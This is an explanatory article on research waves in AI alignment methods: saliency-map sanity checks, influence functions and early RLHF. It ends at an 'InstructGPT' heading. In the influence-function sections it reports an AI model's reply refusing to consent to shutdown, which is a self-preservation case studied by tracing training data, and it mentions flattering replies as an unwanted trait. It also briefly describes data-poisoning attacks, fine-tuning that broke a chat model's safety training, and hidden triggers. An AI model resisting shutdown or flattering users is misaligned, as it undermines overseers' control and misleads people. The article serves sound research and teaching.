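# Waves of enthusiasm for new methods in AI alignment research

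## What a research wave is and how a method's claims are tested

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Many definitions also include an AI's goals and values. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that scientists still largely cannot say what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice current research deals with behaviour. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do this work, as do universities, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Newcomers can also enter the field through short fellowships. For example, MATS's page *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for a programme that lasts 10 to 12 weeks, with an extension of 6 to 12 months for some fellows.

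A research wave is a rapid rise in work on one method after a prominent first result. AI alignment research has had several since 2017. The main ones involved influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less; sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild another network's internal numbers from a few active units; and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a whole curve on each connection instead of the single number an ordinary network learns.

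A wave was a fad if the method's main claims failed and its use then declined. A method is lasting if people other than its developers still use it because it does some task well. Neither label applies while a wave is still growing, and some methods never fit either one.

Popularity is a poor guide to truth. Physicists have joined bandwagons that turned out well and at least one that did not. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), an essay on how physicists come to accept theories, counts quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks) among the good ones, although people joined while there was still reason to question quarks. Cosmologists also once joined a bandwagon for the view that the cosmological constant, a term for the energy of empty space, was negligible. A few colleagues correctly objected that the universe held too little matter for that picture. In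 biomedicine, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) contrasts cancer immunotherapy with cardiac stem cell research, which drew enormous early attention and then lost it. But that study tracks attention, and researchers can lose interest in a true claim or stay interested in a false one.

Even if a method's claims are correct and many people use it, it may make AI no safer than a method that takes fewer resources would. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. They write that many studies in the area assume that such understanding makes systems safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". They also ask of any method whether people could do the same safety task equally well without it.

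### Basic terms

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that represent the input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. For the word "blue" in a sentence, a middle layer of a language model might produce a few thousand numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron.

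A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this word names a colour". In the simplest case, one neuron represents only that feature. According to Barez and colleagues, such a neuron for "blue" would activate strongly whenever the word is "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and push the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons.

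Suppose a team offers a new tool that reads a chatbot's activations and warns of harmful requests. Catching harmful requests is a downstream task, meaning a task that anyone can describe without mentioning the tool. A baseline is a simpler or older method for the same task, such as a second chatbot that reads each request and answers "harmful" or "harmless". A proxy metric is a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. For instance, the team might report how accurately its tool can reconstruct the activations when it wants to know whether the tool helps a person understand them.

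A random control runs the method where there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies one to AI agents that analyse data sets. The agent analyses the real data many times and scores its support for a research question, then does the same with noise. An agent that averaged 80 out of 100 on both would have found nothing, even if its write-up were good. Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders with a similar control.

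### Saliency maps and the weight-randomisation check

The best-known random control in interpretability comes from image recognition. An image classifier takes in pixels and computes a score for every class in its training data, such as "junco" (a small bird) or "tabby cat". A saliency map is a second picture of the same size that colours the pixels with the most effect on one chosen score. The plainest kind uses the gradient. For every pixel of the image x it shows how much the score S would change if that pixel changed slightly:

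E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Gradient maps tend to look like television static, so researchers devised variants that look cleaner. Software computes a gradient by working back from the output through the layers, many of which contain a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ordinary gradient passes back only through units that were positive on the way forward. One variant, Guided Backpropagation, also sets negative values in the gradient itself to zero at each ReLU, which produces crisp maps.

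GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the activation is a stack of coarse grids Aₖ. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then displays the positive part of Σ αₖAₖ, which appears as a soft blob over part of the picture. Guided GradCAM multiplies that blob, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map.

Researchers often chose among these methods by visual appeal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter test. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change when the weights are randomized.

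They took Inception v3, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and drew a map of a junco with each method. Then they replaced the weights of the block nearest the output with random numbers and redrew the maps. They continued downwards, block by block, for 17 stages, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original by four measures: the rank correlation of the pixels with their plus and minus signs, the same correlation without the signs, structural similarity (a patch-by-patch score of how alike two images are), and a comparison of edge directions. They also ran a version that randomised only one layer, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. To see how unrelated pictures score, they compared gradient maps for 50 images with pure noise, and the averages on all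 four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

The gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave the same picture no matter how much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input were visually misleading in a different way. Both multiply the gradient by the image, so the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, even though the signed correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also judged that GradCAM passed, but this result is less clear than their summary suggests, because on Inception v3 its maps' structural similarity to the original stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

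In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers, and drew maps for these networks too. Such a network can only guess on new images, but its Guided Backpropagation maps still marked most of the digit in a way that a casual viewer would find plausible. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same whether the weights were trained or entirely random, so nobody could use it to find out why the network had got a patient's age wrong. An edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced much the same kind of picture.

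Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had worked out the reason a few months earlier, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Consider a network whose first layer consists of random filters, each covering a small patch of the image. For a patch y, the ReLU keeps only the filters w that partly match it, meaning that w·y is positive. Guided Backpropagation then adds up these filters using only positive weights. The filters point in different directions but all lean somewhat towards y, so their differences cancel in the sum, leaving the patch itself, up to scale. The map of the whole image is therefore roughly the input, whichever class the user asked about. An ordinary gradient uses weights of both signs, so the lean towards y cancels too, and only noise remains.

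Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Their proof covers random networks, and trained ones are harder to analyse. They nevertheless saw the predicted effect in VGG-16, a trained classifier, where the Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat hardly changed when they asked for the evidence for another, randomly chosen class.

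Other methods had the same problem. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested a family of methods that modify the backward step, including most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a "relevance" score back from layer to layer. Only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, depended properly on the later layers. Linear algebra explains why several of the others did not. If a rule passes back only positive relevance, each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ, which turns every vector v into a multiple of the same vector c. Here v carries the choice of class, so by the time the calculation reaches the pixels, the class can affect only the overall strength of the map, and normalisation removes even that. On VGG-16, one variant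 of LRP gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Other researchers had used that variant to localise evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### Objections to the check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures skewed the 2018 result. An ImageNet photograph typically has one object in the middle, and even a random network may respond more to that object than to its surroundings. If it does, the correct maps for the trained and random networks look alike, and the similarity is not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they put two small photographs together, say an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs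 for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

This rules out the broadest reading of the 2018 paper, that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the weights. It does less to restore the method's original selling point, because a map that showed where the trained layers respond, regardless of the class, would probably also do well on these tasks. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues had found that the method's maps are insensitive to class.

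Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the scoring instead. Structural similarity includes a term for the covariance of two maps, which is zero for unrelated noise. A method that ignored the network and produced new random noise each time would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their good scores may come from the noise itself. The score is a proxy for dependence on the weights, and it fails in a common way, since anything that makes two maps differ will improve it.

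Binder and colleagues add that randomising the weights near the output leaves the network's lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has shortcut connections around its layers, the class scores before and after they randomised some layers remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should stay similar too. In a different kind of test, they blurred parts of the image and measured how well each map tracked the change in the network's output. Guided Backpropagation comfortably beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients.

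Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network, but their objections undermine using the check to rank methods. An outright failure on the task at hand, such as the matching X-ray maps, still seems damning for anyone who wants to debug that network. A pass is much weaker evidence for a method, because random noise can also pass.

### What became of the methods

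The weight-randomisation check became common. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a new classifier with built-in maps, includes it as a standard test and takes the low similarity as a sign that the maps show what the model relies on. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that this inference is too quick. Theorists also kept trying to explain why modified backpropagation methods produce readable pictures that are insensitive to weight randomisation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is a recent attempt at a single explanation.

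The methods that failed stayed in use, especially in medicine. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses Guided Backpropagation to explain a classifier of heart recordings, and *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) presents Guided GradCAM as one of the standard tools for medical images. GradCAM, which passed, is also in routine use. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) applies it and two related methods to brain scans and measures how well the highlighted area overlaps with the tumour. Measuring overlap is a better test than judging the map by eye, but it shows that the map highlights where a doctor would look, which doesn't necessarily show what the network used.

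Guided Backpropagation is therefore hard to classify. It was attractive because its sharp pictures were claimed to show why a network chose a class. That claim fared badly, but people never stopped using the method, so it was not a fad. It is not clearly a lasting method either, since good results on one blurring test are weak evidence that it does a job well, and its users may simply like the pictures. Input attribution methods as a whole have come to matter only a little for alignment. Barez and colleagues recommend them for triage, debugging and first audits, but consider them insufficient on their own when a safety question depends on the network's internal computation.

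## Influence functions from 2017 to 2026

Training-data attribution links a model's prediction to the examples it learned from, whereas saliency maps link it to parts of the input. Influence functions, the best-known method of training-data attribution, estimate each example's effect so researchers don't have to retrain the model without it. Alignment researchers would like such a tool for cases like a chatbot that asks its user not to switch it off. The chatbot might be imitating science fiction in its training data, or it might have worked out that staying on serves some goal, and the second would be much more worrying.

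Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depended on single observations, often in data sets as small as 24. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to deep learning and started the wave of enthusiasm.

### Deriving the estimate

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let the loss L(z, θ) measure the model's error on an example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

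R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Call the new minimum θ̂ + Δ. If Δ is small, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. Dropping the tiny product of ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so

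Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, which shifts the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). The shift is therefore larger if the example's gradient is large, and if that gradient points in a direction where the other examples' losses hardly curve.

A simple example is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. The mean is the θ that minimises the average of ½(z − θ)². At θ = 4, the gradient for the example 10 is θ − z = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 10 is ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small because it ignores that removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ corrects for this and gives exactly −2. With a thousand examples, the same error would be about 0.1% of the true change.

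Researchers usually care about a prediction more than about the parameters. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the estimated change in that loss:

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the test example is the number 1, removing 10 lowers its loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. The formula gives 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5.

### What breaks in deep networks

The derivation requires θ̂ to be a true minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0, and H to have an inverse. In practice, the inverse is guaranteed to exist if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has one lowest point.

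Deep networks usually lack both properties. Their loss has many minima and flat directions, where the estimate would have to divide by a curvature of zero. In directions that curve downwards, the estimate has the wrong sign. There is no single "model without z", because retraining from different random starting weights produces different networks. And developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting.

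The usual fix for the curvature is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the formula computable but changes the answer. With λ = 1, the estimated effect of removing 10 from the four numbers shrinks from −1.5 to −0.75.

Stopping training early causes a different error. Suppose training on the four numbers had stopped at 5 instead of 4. The formula would give a shift of ¼ × (5 − 10) = −1.25 for removing the 10. Retraining without the 10 to the new minimum would move the parameter from 5 to 2, a shift of −3, but one unit of that comes from finishing the training and would have happened even with the 10 included.

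### The first results

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. But software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Koh and Liang used repeated multiplications of this kind to approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once per test example, then took the dot product of each result with every training gradient. LiSSA, a version of this procedure that samples a few training examples at each step, became the standard.

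Koh and Liang (2017) checked their influence estimates by removing training examples and retraining. For logistic regression, a convex model, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential digits. They also tested a small convolutional network that had not converged and whose Hessian needed damping. For its 100 most influential training examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

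Koh and Liang also showed four uses. They compared how two classifiers of dogs and fish drew on their training pictures. They invisibly altered single training pictures to make the classifier get a chosen test picture wrong, which worked for 57% of the 591 test pictures it had classified correctly. A model that predicted hospital readmissions made many mistakes on children because its training data included only four children, and influence scores showed that those four were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Finally, they flipped 10% of the labels in a spam data set and found that they could repair the data faster by starting with the most influential emails than by starting with those with the highest loss.

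These were good demonstrations, but in all four the trained part of the model had a convex loss. Even for the image classifier, a large network, only the top layer was trained, which amounts to logistic regression. The only evidence for deep networks trained in the usual way came from one network with 2,616 parameters.

### Fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the missing tests in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They first trained networks small enough for an exact Hessian on measurements of iris flowers, then compared the ranking of training examples by influence with the ranking by retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. The loss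 was more curved in deeper networks, which made the formula's straight-line extrapolation less accurate.

Results for larger networks were similar but less consistent. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining fell from 0.95 for the small network that Koh and Liang had used to 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for the highest-loss image was still above 0.6 for most networks. Estimates were often good for the most influential training examples but much worse for those with low scores.

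On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. This result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it looks, because the retraining was too noisy to be a reliable check on the estimates. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

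Single examples are also often the wrong unit, because a developer may want to know how a whole group of documents affected the model. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) had already pointed out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the first-order estimate can be inaccurate when a group is removed. They added a second-order term, which made the estimate more accurate for linear models.

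### A different target

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence-function estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three come from differences between the two procedures. Retraining starts from fresh random weights, whereas the formula starts from the trained ones. Damping in the formula keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Retraining also continues training that had not finished. The other two parts are approximation errors, one from the linear extrapolation and one from the approximate inverse of the Hessian. In every network they tested, these two errors made up the smaller part of the gap.

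They therefore defined another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which the formula does approximate. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped and f(θ, x) the model's output for input x. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The Bregman divergence D measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The PBRF describes a model that "forgets" z while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. The PBRF exists even if training stopped early, because θˢ is by construction the minimum when ε is zero.

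For the mean of the four numbers, with λ = 0 and full training, the PBRF is 2, the same as retraining. If training had stopped with the parameter at 5, the PBRF would shift it by −1.67, compared with −1.25 from the formula and −3 from retraining.

The derivative of the PBRF also replaces H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but is computed as if the outputs were linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so G + λI is always invertible.

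Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen handwritten digits from the training data and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the right answer. The first row of the table is for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard network of weighted sums followed by fixed nonlinear functions, and the other rows are for image networks.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
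|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results in the retraining columns are even worse than those from 2020. One likely reason is that Bae and colleagues removed random examples, while Koh and Liang and Basu and colleagues mostly removed those with the highest scores, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relation between depth and the size of the mismatch, which makes that part of the fragility result less certain. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also re-examined the procedures for validating the method.

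Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. This was an advance, because it gave developers of better approximations a definite target. But it was also a retreat, because a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't establish whether retraining without a document would have prevented a behaviour. The PBRF is a proxy metric, chosen because the formula already approximates it. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact effect of retraining. That seems right for mislabelled examples, because a person can check each one.

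### Cheaper rivals

Other researchers avoided the Hessian. TracIn (2020) follows the training run itself. As Barez and colleagues explain, a training step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), so it changes the loss on a test example by about −η∇L(z_test, θ)·∇L(z, θ). The practical version of TracIn adds up the dot products at several saved checkpoints t:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ)

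A large positive total means that z helped. The method needs no minimum and no inverse, but it misses whatever happened between checkpoints.

Datamodels (2022) go back to retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples it was trained on. Each coefficient is one example's influence. This measures roughly what people want to know but takes far too much compute for large models. TRAK (2023) is a substitute that treats the trained model as linear around its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over a few trained models. According to Barez and colleagues, it comes close to datamodels in quality with much less compute.

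A simpler method is to search the training data for the model's exact words. OLMoTrace does this across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It works well for finding memorised text, but a match does not show that the text caused the output, and the search misses the influence of any text that shares no wording with the output.

### Scaling to language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) brought the method into alignment research. The team, mostly at Anthropic, applied it to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

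The main obstacle was the inverse, because LiSSA has to run up to thousands of steps for every new query. They used an approximation called EK-FAC. It first ignores interactions between layers, so that G falls into one block per layer. For a layer with inputs a, the gradient of the weights is a product of a and s, the gradient at the layer's output. The block is thus an average over products of aaᵀ and ssᵀ. Treating the two as independent gives

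G_layer ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ]

where ⊗, the Kronecker product, builds a large matrix from all products of the entries of two small ones. Its inverse is simply the Kronecker product of the two small inverses. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. EK-FAC then keeps the directions that these factors supply but measures the curvature along each of them again from the data, which corrects some of the error.

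On small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both beat a plain dot product of gradients. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA across several queries. Grosse and colleagues did not compare EK-FAC with retraining, which would have taken far too much compute. They acknowledged that they had not tested how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they cared about.

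One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training texts only shared strings such as "continue existing" with the reply, and one was about the Church of England after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which the crew prepare to leave the ship's computer, Hal, behind. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models generally drew on texts with related ideas rather than matching words. This also held for mathematics, programming and queries across languages.

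Influence was also spread widely, so typical replies did not come from a few memorised documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose distributions were plotted on the largest model, no sequence had enough influence to multiply the reply's probability by e (about 2.7). The estimates also depended heavily on word order. A text in which "first President of the United States" comes before "George Washington" could influence a completion in that order, but a text with the phrases in the opposite order had almost no influence.

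Grosse and colleagues interpreted the role-playing results as a sign that the model was imitating its training data rather than planning. The lists make this plausible, but a model that did plan might also have learned how to talk about shutdown from stories about Hal. The evidence is also indirect, because the assistant's reply came from a larger model that had been fine-tuned (trained further on selected data), while the influence scores came from smaller models that had not. The team also used only the MLP layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

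### Failures on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on tasks with an expected answer. They fine-tuned two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. This broke the models' safety training. Llama 2 then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% when all the fine-tuning examples were harmless. An attribution method given a harmful reply should therefore rank the harmful training examples first.

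When half the training examples were harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful one as the most influential at least 82% of the time. When 8% were harmful, they did so only 0.1% to 7% of the time for Llama 2 and 10% to 21% for Mistral. The baseline, which looks for training examples whose activations resemble those of the reply, scored 98% and 96%. For a reply about insider trading, one influence method selected a text on recycling paper, while the baseline selected one on stealing someone's identity. The baseline also did better at matching sentences to training examples with the same emotion and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger.

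Li and colleagues blame errors in the approximate inverse, uncertain convergence, and the definition of influence itself, since a large change in parameters may hardly change behaviour. Unusually large gradients may also have contributed. Random guessing would have scored about 8% in the hardest case, so a score of 0.1% means that certain harmless examples repeatedly ranked highest. Examples with large gradients can do this, and later methods often rescale gradients to prevent it. The study did not include EK-FAC.

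The test also favours similarity-based methods, because Li and colleagues assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the reply. This is reasonable for harmful data, since their fine-tuning runs showed that the harmful examples caused the harm. It is less reasonable for emotions, where a model might learn what sadness is partly from examples of joy. Even so, a developer looking for harmful examples in a small data set should evidently start with the baseline, which needs less compute.

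Influence methods have also performed poorly at finding texts that state a given fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which BM25, a decades-old keyword search formula, beat a recent influence method at this task. It also cites a study that used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a text supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 results in only 30% to 55% of cases.

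### Tests by retraining and better approximations

Researchers have since improved the approximation of the inverse Hessian further. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative method, ASTRA, that needs less tuning than LiSSA. Averaging scores over several models trained from different random seeds also helps. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) tested whether better approximations improve the scores even though deep networks are far from meeting the derivation's assumptions. In a controlled classification task, they consistently did. However, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain on language models from EK-FAC's last correction and left it out, so the benefit may depend on the setting.

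Their own study is the most direct test so far on language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each property they studied, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that showed the property. One property was the grammar rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and others were single facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If the full model got a test sentence right and the filtered model got it wrong, the removed sentences had evidently taught the property. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly.

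The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. Results also varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. Ranking sentences without the property highly is not necessarily a fault, because language models can learn a rare construction from related ones. In an earlier experiment, models still accepted phrases like "a beautiful five days" after researchers removed every such phrase from the training text.

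*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to look for such indirect sources. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences. This is good evidence that the scores track causes and not just resemblance, although doing better than random is a weak test. The check took about 5,700 GPU-hours even with small models, which helps explain why so few people retrain. Other papers still use the substitute target. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF.

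### Tracing unwanted behaviour

For alignment, the most useful version of influence functions would trace an unwanted trait in a fine-tuned model to the training examples behind it, so that developers could remove those examples. The standard formula is poorly suited to this because it explains the loss on one particular reply. Given a flattering reply about gardening, it may pick out texts about gardening rather than examples of flattery. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead measures how training examples affect an internal representation of the trait, such as a direction in the activations. It replaces ∇L(z_test) in the formula with the gradient of a measure of that representation. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds examples tied to the trait more directly than the standard formula does.

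After finding influential training examples, developers still have to decide what to do with them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers delete or reweight the examples, and it compares both with rewriting the responses in them. Influence scores may be similarly unreliable for attackers. Infusion, a recent method, uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. It reliably changed the behaviour of image models, but its effects on language models faded with longer training. Koh and Liang had expected their own attack to become harder with more data.

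*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the scores to weight the examples from which researchers build a steering vector, a direction they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Newer alternatives are also appearing. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model briefly towards and away from its own reply and check which training examples' losses change. Different kinds of methods can explain the same behaviour differently, so *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the explanation they prefer. This is a risk for an auditor who relies on a single method, for instance in a copyright dispute.

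### Which claims survived, and why interest returned

The mathematics was never in doubt for convex models, and Koh and Liang's results for those models hold up, including the repair of mislabelled data. Their broader claim, that the estimates stay accurate as the assumptions weaken, is false for the effect of removing single examples from ordinary deep networks. Two weaker claims have replaced it. The first, that the scores approximate the PBRF, is well supported. The second, that high-scoring examples tend to matter more than random ones, is more useful, and the retraining studies of 2026 support it for small language models. Whether it holds for unwanted behaviour in the largest models is still open. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether influence functions can reliably identify the data that developers would need to filter out.

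Interest returned because Bae and colleagues gave researchers a reason to think the scores were meaningful and EK-FAC made them practical to compute, not because anyone had overturned the results of 2020. Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse worked on both papers, so the revival owed a lot to a small group. Researchers wanted the method for language models, which learn from far more text than anyone can read and whose behaviour often has no obvious source. Keyword search and comparing activations work well when the source resembles the output, but they help much less when it doesn't, as with a scene about Hal that shares hardly any words with a chatbot's plea. Influence functions still have few competitors in such cases.

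Influence functions are not a fad, because researchers who had no part in the original work still develop and use them. The strongest reason to consider them a lasting method is their use in searching for indirect causes, though only a handful of studies support this so far.

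## Human feedback, linear probes and steering vectors: methods that stayed in use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) dates from 2017, the same year as Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it in building their chatbots. Linear probes, which read a property off a model's activations, and steering vectors, which change the activations, have also stayed in use. Contrast-consistent search, a kind of probe that needs no labels, appeared in December 2022 and then faded, although it is mathematically very close to an ordinary linear probe.

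### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well for video games, which keep score, but nobody knows how to write down the reward for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided the problem by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the program at work and asking which clip they preferred.

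A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a reward. If the rewards add up to r₁ for the first clip and r₂ for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the prediction. Chess ratings likewise predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

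The program then trains on the predicted reward while people keep judging new clips. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the judgements at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so rallies never ended. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true score, which they hid from the program and used to train a baseline with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 700 human judgements, the method nearly matched the baseline on the robotics tasks. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 judgements, were mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, but it beat the baseline at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. They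 also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula. That took 900 judgements and less than an hour.

Earlier researchers had already trained programs on human comparisons, but only on much simpler tasks. The new result was that the method worked with deep networks and was cheap. People judged fewer than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. One gap in the evidence was that the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks.

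### InstructGPT

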